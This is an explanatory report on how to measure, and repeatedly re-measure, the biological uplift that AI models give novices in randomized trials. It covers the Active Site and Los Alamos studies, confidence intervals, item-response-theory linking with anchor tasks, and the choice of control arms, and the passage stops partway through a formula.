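# Measuring biological uplift repeatedly across generations of AI models

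## What an uplift trial measures and why one result goes out of date

Biological uplift is the difference in performance on biological work between people with access to an AI model and similar people without it. The work may be harmless, such as growing cells for a student project. Developers and governments measure uplift mainly because some of the same skills could help somebody make a biological weapon, and they want to know whether a new model makes those skills available to people who lack them.

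Written tests of a model alone used to be informative, because a model that did worse than experts on biology questions was unlikely to help a novice much. By early 2025 this reasoning no longer applied. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from the experts' own specialties, as Luca Righetti recounts in an essay for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026). A high score does not show whether a beginner can do laboratory work with the model that they could not do without it.

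An uplift trial measures how much an AI model adds to what people can do with ordinary online sources. Researchers randomly assign participants to arms (groups whose members all work under the same conditions), give every arm the same tasks and compare the results. In the simplest design, one arm has an AI model and ordinary online sources, while the other, the internet-only control, has only the online sources. The control is needed because a patient novice can already learn a good deal with a search engine.

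Uplift trials randomly assign who gets the AI model because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be more motivated or better with computers, and might have done better anyway. Random assignment evens out these differences between the groups on average, so any gap in the results comes from the AI or from luck.

In some trials, participants write plans or answer questions on a computer. Others take place in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological material. Wet-lab trials are slower and rarer. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies across several fields. Six of the studies concerned biology, and the median study had 110 participants.

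Researchers usually report the result as two numbers. Let p1 be the share of the AI arm that succeeds at a task and p0 the share of the control arm that does.

- Risk difference = p1 − p0
- Risk ratio = p1 / p0

("Risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome was usually an illness. Here the outcome is a success.) The risk difference gives the extra successes per hundred people, and the risk ratio gives how many times as likely success becomes. One can change while the other stays the same. If 10% of the control arm and 20% of the AI arm succeed, the difference is 10 points and the ratio is 2. If both arms later improve by 10 points, the difference is still 10 points but the ratio drops to 1.5. Anyone who compares trials therefore needs p0 as well as the reported difference or ratio.

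Either number comes with a confidence interval, because another draw of participants would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the same trial. Loosely, it is the range of true effects that the data do not rule out. For a risk difference between arms of n1 and n0 people, the usual approximation is

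(p1 − p0) ± 1.96 × √[ p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0 ]

so quadrupling the number of participants only halves the width.

### The Active Site trial

The largest public wet-lab trial of AI uplift ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit, conducted it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports it in full. The 153 participants were novices, most of them undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They all took the same four-hour course in using AI models before an independent statistician randomized them in a single batch, 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only control.

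The laboratory then opened for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone, with a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to work out which equipment and materials to use. The control arm could search online, watch videos, and read papers and forums, but could not post questions. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.

Participants in the AI arm had the same sources and could also choose among models from three developers. At the start these were o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 family from OpenAI, the Gemini 2.5 models from Google, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to them when they were released in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that stop answers to dangerous questions, so the trial measured help that an ordinary customer might not have received.

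The five tasks model the route from a known genetic sequence to a virus, using only low-risk materials. The preregistered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

Participants knew whether they had an AI model, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers and mixed those from both arms together before assessment, and the analysts wrote their code before they learned who had been in which arm. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counts them as not having finished, which keeps the two groups as they were randomly assigned.

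| Task | Purpose | Internet-only | With AI | Risk difference, points (95% CI) | Risk ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Warm-up: handling very small volumes accurately | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | Keeping human cells alive over several generations | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | Assembling pieces of DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
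| Virus production | Producing a harmless laboratory virus | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | Primary outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only nine people achieved the primary outcome, four in the AI arm and five in the control arm. One more success in the AI arm would have brought the ratio of success rates to almost exactly 1. The interval is wide enough that AI access could have cut the chance of success to a quarter or multiplied it by two and a half.

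The researchers chose the sample size expecting 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish, and outside experts and superforecasters also predicted far more successes than occurred. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

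Cell culture showed the clearest sign that AI helped. In the AI arm 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the control arm, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This second comparison calls for some caution because it excludes people after randomization, when the arm they were in may have affected whether they stayed for all eight weeks, and because the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks at once.

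Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. Given the model and its starting assumptions, the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Under the same model, the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. (The primary outcome also has an upper limit of 2.62, but this is a coincidence, since the two calculations are different.) The team chose this analysis after the fact, so its result is better used as a starting estimate for a later trial than treated as confirmed.

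When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI arm also had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning, a task on which the AI models often gave wrong answers, according to the chat transcripts. The 22 steps are not independent, because anyone who finishes a task must have completed its earlier steps. A separate statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI users got further.

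Results for individual steps matter when trials are repeated, because a later trial that recorded only the primary outcome could miss a real improvement in the models. Active Site notes that when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can noticeably change the result, while differences are easier to detect on tasks and steps with success rates closer to 50%.

### Four things that can change between two trials

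Active Site calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025. Suppose a second team runs a similar trial two years later and finds that 80% of people succeed at cell culture with AI and 60% without. The risk difference would have risen from about 14 percentage points to 20. Better models may explain the increase, but the model is only one of four things that could have changed between the trials.

**The model.** Participants receive a model together with the developer's hidden instructions, the tools attached to it and the filters around it. Developers can change any of these without notice. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was preparing a cybersecurity study when a model started to refuse many more requests under the same name, and the practitioner could no longer get the earlier version. In the Active Site trial, participants in the AI arm chose freely among several models.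 OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the text that participants generated, Gemini 2.5 for 32.6% and Claude for 25.7%. A second trial with "the leading models of the day" would change both that mixture and the capability of each model in it.

**The users' skill with AI.** A trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well people use it. Righetti makes this point in the METR essay, and mentions that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, though a photo of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Someone with two more years of daily AI use may get more from the same model.

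How much this held people back in 2025 is unclear. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, nor did those who uploaded more images. But the intervals around those findings are wide, and heavy use is a poor measure of skilled use because people who are struggling may well ask more questions.

Measured uplift depends on how well the control group does without AI, which can change from one trial to the next. Control participants may do better because of new videos, better search engines or more prior training in biology. If their success at cell culture rose from 55% to 65% while the AI arm stayed at 69%, uplift would fall from 14 points to 4 even though no model had become worse. It is also hard to keep AI out of the control arm. The Active Site firewalls seem to have worked, since only 4 of 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use,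 and excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. But AI tools are spreading into ordinary software, so a control arm without them resembles everyday life less each year. Researchers can keep blocking these tools so that results stay comparable with 2025, or allow them for realism, in which case the trial would measure uplift over ordinary software that includes AI rather than over no AI.

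Uplift results are hard to compare across trials when the tasks or the grading change. Before anyone knew which participants had been in which arm, the Active Site team lowered the threshold for success at virus production because the original was unrealistic for the quantities of material supplied. This was harmless within the trial, since the same threshold applied to both arms, but a later team that used the original threshold would record fewer successes from identical work. Changing the kind of task can have a much larger effect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the Active Site result with a study in which novices did biosecurity-related tasks on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as internet-only controls. The difference between Active Site's 1.42 and this 4.16 can't be read as a tripling of uplift over time, because the two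 studies set different tasks and scored them differently. The review suggests that AI may simply help more with digital analysis than with physical execution.

A little notation shows why the four cannot be untangled afterwards. Write m for the model, s for the users' skill with AI, b for what people can do without AI, and t for the tasks and their grading. The uplift U in one trial is then

U = p1(m, s, b, t) − p0(b, t)

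The control arm's success depends only on b and t. The AI arm's success depends on all four, because AI users also have the internet and their own two hands. If s, b and t are the same in both trials, the control terms cancel and the change in uplift is

U2 − U1 = p1(m2, s, b, t) − p1(m1, s, b, t)

which is the effect of replacing the old model with the new one, for those users and those tasks. If any of the other three has moved, the cancellation fails.

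In the imagined second trial, the control arm's success rate rose from 55% to 60%. Unless that rise was due to chance, b or t must have changed, but we can't tell which from the success rates. A control arm that stayed at 55% would have suggested that b and t were stable, but we would still have learned nothing about s, because p0 does not depend on it. The AI arm's rise from 69% to 80% could be due to a better model or to users who had learned to ask better questions, and two success rates per trial are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

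Subtracting the control arm's result removes b and t only if they shift both arms by the same number of points, and there is no general reason to expect that. Every model has zero uplift on a task so hard that nobody succeeds or so easy that everybody does. Between those extremes, a more lenient threshold can widen or narrow the gap between the arms, depending on how many people in each were just short of passing.

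So researchers can attribute a later result to the model only if they hold the other three fixed or measure how much each has changed. Tasks and thresholds are the easiest to hold fixed, since a team can write them down and reuse them. Researchers can't fix the public's familiarity with AI, so they have to measure it among the people who enroll. One practitioner in the study by Paskov and colleagues doubted that even the same group of people would be comparable after six months, given how quickly they get used to these systems.

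Even when all of this goes well, chance still affects the results. For cell culture, the Active Site interval extends about 15 points to either side of the estimate. The margin on the difference between two independent trials of that size is √2 times as large, or a little over 21 points. The 6-point rise in the imagined example, from 14 to 20, would fall well inside that margin.

### One-off, repeated and continuous trials

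Most uplift trials so far have been run once, on the models available at the time, and then published. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small example. Before releasing its model Beam, Reflection asked a few novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus, without doing any laboratory work. Some used Beam and others used an existing model, Kimi K3, and Reflection scored the plans against 14 indicators. It concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, and lists the small sample and a significant outlier as limitations.

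Reflection had to decide whether Beam would add to what people could already get elsewhere, and the comparison suits that decision. It doesn't fully support the conclusion, though, because comparing two models can show which one helps more, but showing that neither helps requires a group of people without a model. The next developer will also use a different reference model and scoring list, so its figure won't be comparable with this one.

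The alternative is a standing protocol, a written study design that researchers fix in advance and rerun with only the model changed. Each complete run, on the models available at the time, is a round. In the METR essay, Righetti proposes rounds roughly twice a year, with quick automated tests on each new model in between. The fixed design holds t constant, and a new control arm in every round shows whether b has changed. If a model is released just after a round, researchers may not test it with people for months. Righetti accepts this delay when a developer can still tighten the model's safeguards after release, but not when the release is irreversible.

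Keeping the same trial design also keeps its mistakes. The primary outcome in the Active Site trial was so rare that an exact repeat would be nearly as uninformative as the first trial, which cost $1.9 million in 2025. After such a result, a sensible team would revise the protocol once before freezing it. The practical obstacle is that each round needs new people; as one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run."

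A continuous trial recruits participants indefinitely and randomly assigns each one to an AI arm or a control arm. When a developer launches a new model, people who later join the AI arm use that one. Righetti raises the idea in a footnote, for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. The Active Site trial gave its AI arm new models partway through, but it was not a continuous trial because all 153 participants had started together. Researchers running a continuous trial can compare people who joined in the same weeks, so that changes in the internet or in public familiarity with AI affect both arms of each comparison.

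The drawback is that few people test each model. If 150 people joined over a year in which the trial used four models one after another, each model would have fewer than 20 users and about as many controls, a quarter of the numbers that already proved too small in 2025. A participant in a trial like Active Site's needs eight weeks, so some would still be using one model when the next came out. The protocol has to specify beforehand whether they switch.

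## Tasks and model access that can be reused from round to round

Small details of a trial's design can greatly change its result, as a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory illustrates. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no wet-lab experience to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1.

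On the first attempt, three of the five AI users and one of the five controls got through all three days, a risk difference of 40 percentage points and a risk ratio of 3. If second attempts are included, four AI users and three controls got through, so the difference falls to 20 points and the ratio to 1.33. A final laboratory test found the protein in samples from three AI users and two controls, a ratio of 1.5. Each is a reasonable way to score the same ten people, so a team repeating the pilot with a newer model would need to know which one to use.

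Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, for example by helping them write another prompt. A more generous expert would have produced more successes, so a standing protocol has to be detailed enough for a team that never met the original researchers to run the same trial.

### What to keep and what to update

| Item | What the protocol states | From one round to the next |
|---|---|---|
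| Task text | Exact wording, handouts and background information | Identical |
| Materials | Equipment, supplies and permitted substitutes | Identical, or a substitute that staff have tested against the original |
| Time limit | Hours in the laboratory, calendar days and number of attempts | Identical |
| Success criterion | The measurement and the threshold for passing | Identical |
| Milestones | Each intermediate step and the evidence that someone completed it | Identical |
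| Help from staff | When staff step in and what they may say | Identical |
| Model version | The developer's exact version name, the settings and the dates of access | New model, chosen by the same rule |
| Tools | Search, file and image upload, ability to run software | Whatever the new model normally comes with |
| Safeguards | Whether filters against dangerous requests are on or off | Same policy |
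| Elicitation | Hours of user training, staff time spent on prompts, reasoning effort, spending limit | Same budget, new content |

Elicitation means the prompting, tools and training used to get a model's best performance. Freezing it along with the task would underestimate newer models. For example, a 2026 model might be able to search the literature for an hour, run analysis software and compare this week's photographs with last week's, but participants couldn't use these abilities through a plain chat window kept from the 2025 round.

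The Los Alamos team saw how much the interface matters when it tried two versions of ChatGPT. Volunteers in early tests found the version that accepted video and speech distracting, and its instructions often mentioned pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The team then switched to o1 with text prompts and its "deep research" mode. This seemed to solve the problem, but people complained that the long answers slowed them down.

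A protocol can fix the rule for choosing the interface rather than the interface itself. It might specify the most capable model the developer was selling 30 days before the first session, with every tool that ordinary subscribers get and four hours of up-to-date training for participants. The trial then measures the combined effect of the model, tools and training, so an improvement may come from a better tool rather than a better model. This is usually acceptable in a risk assessment, because a malicious user would have the tools too.

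Researchers need to keep safeguard settings the same in every round because trials with the filters on and off measure different things. A trial with the filters off measures how much the model could help someone who had bypassed them, while a trial with the filters on measures how much it would help an ordinary customer. If researchers switched from off to on between rounds, the effect of the filters would look like a drop in the model's capability.

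### Holding the model still during a round

The model should stay the same within a round, but researchers often can't ensure this. The best account of the problem is an interview study by Paskov and colleagues. In July and August 2025 they contacted 53 people who had run or were running uplift studies, whom they found through published studies and interviewees' referrals. Sixteen agreed to interviews, which lasted 30 to 70 minutes. Two researchers coded every transcript, and the team grouped the findings into nine methodological challenges.

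The team rated each challenge by how far it came from the nature of language models rather than from trials in general. Only one, the difficulty of keeping the tested model the same throughout a study, received the top rating, which the team reserved for problems with little or no precedent in earlier trials. If every participant gets a model update at once, the comparison between arms is still sound, but it measures a changing system rather than one model. If some participants get the update earlier than others, members of the AI arm no longer all have the same treatment.

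Interviewees proposed that developers guarantee a fixed model version for the length of a study, label every version and configuration, and give researchers access to saved versions through secure environments. A guarantee that covers one study is too short for a repeated trial, because researchers may want to compare the old model with its successor a year later. It's also unclear whether developers would agree to any of this, since only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company.

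In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give 33 guidelines based on five principles. Four principles concern whether a study supports its conclusions, and the fifth covers transparency, repeatability and verification. They tell researchers to pin the model version, requesting one exact version and staying with it, so that a model change doesn't distort the comparison between trial arms.

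Outsiders can't keep a copy of most commercial models, so Kelly and colleagues argue that repeating a study depends on logs, prompts and other records of how people used the model. They list details that studies often omit, including the model version, prompts, settings, interface, usage policies and any departures from the original plan. With such records, another team can reconstruct what participants had, though it can't use a model that the developer has withdrawn.

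Some evaluators already record this much. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risk, states in its report on one unreleased model that it used the more recent of two checkpoints (saved versions of the model) at the "xhigh" level of reasoning effort. Recording only "ChatGPT" would describe the model poorly, because models change over time. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026.

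### How tasks wear out

Even if its records are perfect, a task is useful only while its difficulty suits the participants. Active Site's primary outcome was too hard from the start. Its micropipetting task was nearly too easy, because 78% of the controls passed and no AI model could have raised the pass rate by more than 22 percentage points.

Tests that AI models take by themselves show how quickly tasks become too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Nearly half were saturated, meaning they no longer distinguished well between models, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones. In biology, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes how models matched and then outperformed human experts on several benchmarks within two years.

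Tasks can also leak. Suppose 30% of the control arm and 50% of the AI arm succeed at a planning task. If the next model's training data includes the answer, the AI arm might rise to 80% while the control arm stays at 30%. Measured uplift would then grow from 20 points to 50, even if the model were no better at helping with unfamiliar work. If someone instead posts a full solution on a public website, both arms can find it and might reach 80%, in which case measured uplift would fall to zero.

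Leaks probably matter less for wet-lab tasks, because instructions for standard techniques are already widely available online and participants still have to carry them out by hand.

Keeping tasks secret prevents false gains from leaks, but it doesn't stop them from becoming too easy as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written or selected by experts held up better, while keeping the test data private made no such difference. This evidence comes from comparing existing benchmarks, not from an experiment, but it suggests that a protocol needs tasks that are difficult as well as secret.

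One remedy is a reserve of tasks that no model or participant has seen. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a small test that OpenAI built on this principle. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results, and the model estimated the probability that each experiment supported a given hypothesis. The answers could not have been in published training data. But each question works only until its author publishes the result, so a team that wanted to repeat the test for years would need a steady supply of new results.

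Researchers can also write parallel versions of a task, which require the same skills but differ in their details. Versions that look equally hard may still differ in difficulty. The simplest check is to randomly assign participants to the versions within one round and compare success rates before relying on either version alone.

Both remedies cost money, and several people whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted organizations to share the cost through common task libraries. One suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers beforehand how well each task represents the real activity, and recording what they think a given result would imply. This would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later. But sharing tasks exposes them to more people. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through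 CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. A library therefore needs some tasks that few people can see.

The Los Alamos team recommends choosing a task that few or no people can complete without AI, because a task that most controls can complete leaves little room for uplift. Its own task was too easy by this standard, although the experts' help makes the success rates hard to interpret. The team suggests adding obstacles, such as less time, missing supplies or mislabeled samples. This is sensible advice for a task that has to last several rounds, but Active Site's experience shows the risk that the AI arm will fail as well, in which case the first few rounds will show nothing.

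### Linking rounds with anchor tasks

If a team replaces every worn-out task, it can no longer compare its new scores with the old ones. The usual solution is to keep some anchor tasks unchanged from round to round and add new ones alongside them. Examination boards do the same to compare students who took different versions of an exam.

The calculation relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of tasks and the ability of the people attempting them on one scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a person succeeds at a task is

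P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a, called discrimination, is how sharply the chance of success depends on ability. (This b is unrelated to the b in the previous section, which stood for people's performance without AI.) In an uplift trial, θ describes what a person can do with the help available, so a useful AI model raises it. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. With a = 1, the chance is 73% for someone one unit above the difficulty and 88% for two units above.

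The same model shows why very easy and very hard tasks reveal so little. The information that one attempt gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 50%. At a success rate of 2% or 98%, it is about a thirteenth of that maximum. A test that works well for one group can therefore work badly for another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies item response theory to a set of logical proof tasks. Most of the tasks separated middling language models well, but none was very good at separating very weak ones from each other.

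The formula does not determine where zero lies on the scale or how large a unit is. For instance, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities the same. Statisticians usually scale the participants' abilities to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a team does this separately in each round, the average is 0 every time, even if everyone has improved.

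Anchor tasks solve this problem because their difficulty should not have changed. Suppose that three anchors have difficulties of −1.0, 0.2 and 1.4 in round 1. In round 2, on its own scale, the estimates are −1.6, −0.6 and 0.4. The anchors span 2.4 units in round 1 and 2.0 in round 2, so a round 2 unit is worth 2.4/2.0 = 1.2 round 1 units. The average difficulty is 0.2 in round 1 and −0.6 in round 2, so the shift is 0.2 − 1.2 × (−0.6) = 0.92. The conversion is then

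round 1 scale = 1.2 × (round 2 scale) + 0.92

It returns all three anchors to their original difficulties. The team can now convert the average ability of each arm in the same way.

| | Round 1 | Round 2, own scale | Round 2, on the round 1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-only control | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.44 |
| AI arm | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.40 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

The control arm improved by 0.64 units and the AI arm by 1.20, although the control arm seemed to have become worse before the conversion. On the hardest anchor, with a = 1, an average control participant's chance of success rose from 17% to 28%, and an average AI user's from 23% to 50%.

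The conversion also works for new tasks. If a task from the reserve has a difficulty of 1.5 on the round 2 scale, its difficulty on the round 1 scale is 2.72. With a = 1 on that scale, an average AI user from round 1 would have had about a 7% chance of completing the task, although nobody in that round saw it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a simpler, related method to place AI models and benchmarks on a single scale.

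Suppose a solution to the hardest anchor becomes public between the rounds, and its estimated difficulty in round 2 is −0.4 instead of 0.4. A team that still treated its difficulty as unchanged would greatly overestimate the participants' improvement and put the AI arm at about 2.7 instead of 1.40. The other two anchors still agree with each other, so a careful analyst would notice that the hardest one doesn't fit and drop it. With only two anchors, the analyst couldn't tell which one had changed, so a protocol should have several more anchors than the minimum.

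AI can change how hard tasks are relative to one another. A new model might make planning an experiment much easier while barely helping with pipetting. Estimating the conversion from the control arms alone reduces this problem because they have no AI model, but it also leaves a smaller sample. Linking corrects for differences between tasks but not for the imprecision of a small sample. With 75 controls and a = 1, the estimated difficulty of an anchor that half of them pass has a standard error of roughly 0.23 units in each round, which is more than half the gap between the arms in round 1 of the example.

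Item response theory can also help decide which tasks to keep. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, August 2026) applied it to biology benchmarks to find out what AI can newly do. RAND reports in its summary that "many" tasks are no longer informative, but doesn't give a number. Other tasks still distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers believe are relevant to real-world risks.

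An overall average can hide gains of this kind. If every recent model passes 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, a new model that doubles the success rate on the other 30 from 30% to 60% raises the average score by only 9 points, from 79% to 88%. The RAND results can help a team choose tasks for its next round, but they concern what models can do, and a task on which two models score differently may not show a difference between the people who use them.

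### Detailed description or a fixed primary outcome

After running its pilot, the Los Alamos team concluded that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that participants differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They would rather record each step in detail, including the number and type of mistakes and how people used the AI model. They add that regulators and developers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies.

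To make such a record possible, they recommend dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. In their pilot, only one control participant and three AI users reached the third day on the first attempt, and all four passed. The other six had no chance to show whether they could do that part.

Repeating a study strengthens the case for describing participants' mistakes. A change in the success rate does not show why people did better or worse, but a record of their mistakes might show that they no longer receive instructions to press buttons that do not exist and now fail because they misread their results. Observers can learn this by watching a few people. Developers could act on this evidence, and researchers could use it to decide which steps to measure in the next round.

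However, description alone can't show whether uplift has grown. In the pilot, four of the ten people succeeded on the first attempt, three of them with AI. If AI had made no difference, random assignment would still have produced a gap at least that large, in either direction, about half the time. Researchers need larger groups and random assignment because people vary, yet the team gives this variation as a reason to abandon formal tests.

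A detailed record also gives researchers many results to choose from. If a trial tests 22 independent steps at the usual 0.05 threshold and AI has no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is about 68%. Steps in the same task are related, so the chance would usually be lower, but in every round researchers will still be tempted to emphasize whichever step looks most striking. They prevent this by naming one primary outcome in advance and keeping it.

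The Los Alamos team offers a rule of thumb for the size of the AI arm. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people, so that the study can detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. Such an attacker would make about 100 attempts on average, so even rare successes matter. But if each participant has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of producing even one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

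By contrast, Kelly and colleagues set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. At 80% power, this requires about 70% more participants. The stricter threshold is easier to justify for the first claim that AI helps novices than for later rounds, where the main question is how much the effect has changed. For a rare outcome like Active Site's, it would make the trial too large for most teams to run.

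A better compromise is to base the primary outcome on the detailed record. Before round 1, researchers could choose the average share of segments completed per person as the main result, with everyone attempting every segment. Suppose there are ten segments, about half of the participants pass each one, and any two segments have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of a person's share is then 37% of the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. For the same difference in percentage points, 100 participants would give about as much precision as 270 would with a single pass-or-fail task.

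## Comparison arms that allow one model generation to be set against another

Suppose that in one trial, 6% of the control arm, who use ordinary online sources, succeed at a task, compared with 12% of the arm using AI model A. A year later, a team repeats the trial with a newer model, model B, and 12% of the control arm and 24% of the AI arm succeed. The risk ratio is 2 in both trials, but the risk difference has doubled from 6 percentage points to 12. A researcher could truthfully report that uplift hasn't changed or that it has doubled, depending on which measure they use.

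Neither number measures how much model B contributed, because the control arm improved too. To find out, the team could include a carried-over model arm, whose members use the previous round's model. Suppose 20% of them succeed.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-only control | 6% | 12% |
| Model A | 12% | 20% |
| Model B | not yet released | 24% |

Model A's uplift was 6 points at first and 8 when it was retested, though the model hadn't changed, perhaps because people had learned to use AI better. Model B's uplift was 12 points, 4 more than Model A's in the retest. The newer model therefore accounts for 4 of the 6 points by which uplift rose. A team that hadn't carried over the Model A arm would probably have credited Model B with all 6.

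### What each arm measures

The internet-only control shows how many people would have succeeded without the model, so every claim about uplift depends on it. But a change in uplift between rounds may come from something other than the model.

A carried-over arm, in which some participants use the old model, removes most of this problem. Participants using the old and new models come from the same pool, work in the same weeks and can search the same internet, so the difference between their results measures what the new model adds for today's users.

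Comparing an arm that has the new model with one that has an older model also reduces a problem that several practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues. Participants know whether they have an AI model, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. When both arms have a model, researchers can use the same plain interface for both and not reveal which model is which. This is harder if the new model comes with tools that the old one lacks.

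The old model must still be available, which outside researchers can't guarantee for most commercial models. One solution is to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, so that the same model could appear in every round for years. It would also be a relevant comparison for policy, because nobody can withdraw it from malicious users.

A model can also attempt the task without a human participant. This is inexpensive to repeat with every release, though for wet-lab tasks it covers only the parts that can be done in writing. In the Active Site trial, participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. AI users submitted their first requests sooner than controls did, but Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. Giving the models the same inventory and goal would help show whether the models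 couldn't choose correctly or participants didn't know how to ask.

If a model alone chooses correctly 90% of the time and people using it only 40%, better user training could raise uplift a lot without a new model. If the model alone also scores 40%, training users probably won't help much. But a model-alone result doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't involve a person.

The one interviewee from an AI company suggested to Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could also test the tasks in pilot studies before people do, which might expose badly designed tasks or unintended shortcuts at low cost.

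### Why the internet-only baseline moves

The "internet-only" arm changes from year to year because search engines now put AI answers above their results and question-and-answer sites have added AI tools. Active Site blocked AI overviews in search, along with tools such as Reddit Answers and GitHub Copilot. A firewall can block these because each has an address or a recognizable place on the page, but it can't easily filter out ordinary web pages written with AI.

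AI-written pages bring some of the effect of AI into the control arm, which could raise or lower its results. A clear explanation of cell culture would help a beginner, while a page that confidently recommends the wrong materials would hinder one.

It is also hard to say which tools count as AI. A university researcher told Paskov and colleagues that control participants always have some technology, including software that "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI". Interviewees wanted researchers to state which tools or workflow the AI model replaces, and to agree on standard sets of control conditions for common settings.

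A study can handle the moving baseline by running two control arms, one with AI blocked as far as possible and one with ordinary internet access. Suppose 10% of participants succeed with AI blocked, 16% with the ordinary internet and 22% with the new model. The model's uplift is then 12 percentage points over the AI-blocked arm and 6 over the ordinary-internet arm. The 6-point difference between the two controls measures the effect of the AI help that people now get without looking for it. The extra arm is expensive, so a team might include it only every few rounds.

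If the comparison arm uses only the ordinary internet, measured uplift may shrink toward zero as AI spreads through the internet, even while more and more novices succeed. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide a large change in what people can do. Comparing each model only with its predecessor has the same weakness, because five generations that each add 4 points would look harmless individually but add 20 points in total. A standing protocol should therefore report every arm's success rate as well as the differences between arms, and compare the latest model with both round 1 and the previous round.

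### When controls use AI anyway

Some people in the control arm will use AI despite the rules. A government or university researcher testing a drug can usually keep it from the control group, but a participant in an uplift trial may have a chatbot on their phone. Let c be the share of the control arm that uses AI, and suppose these people benefit as much as the AI arm does. The control arm's success rate is then (1 − c)p0 + c × p1. Subtracting this from p1 gives

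observed difference = (1 − c) × true difference

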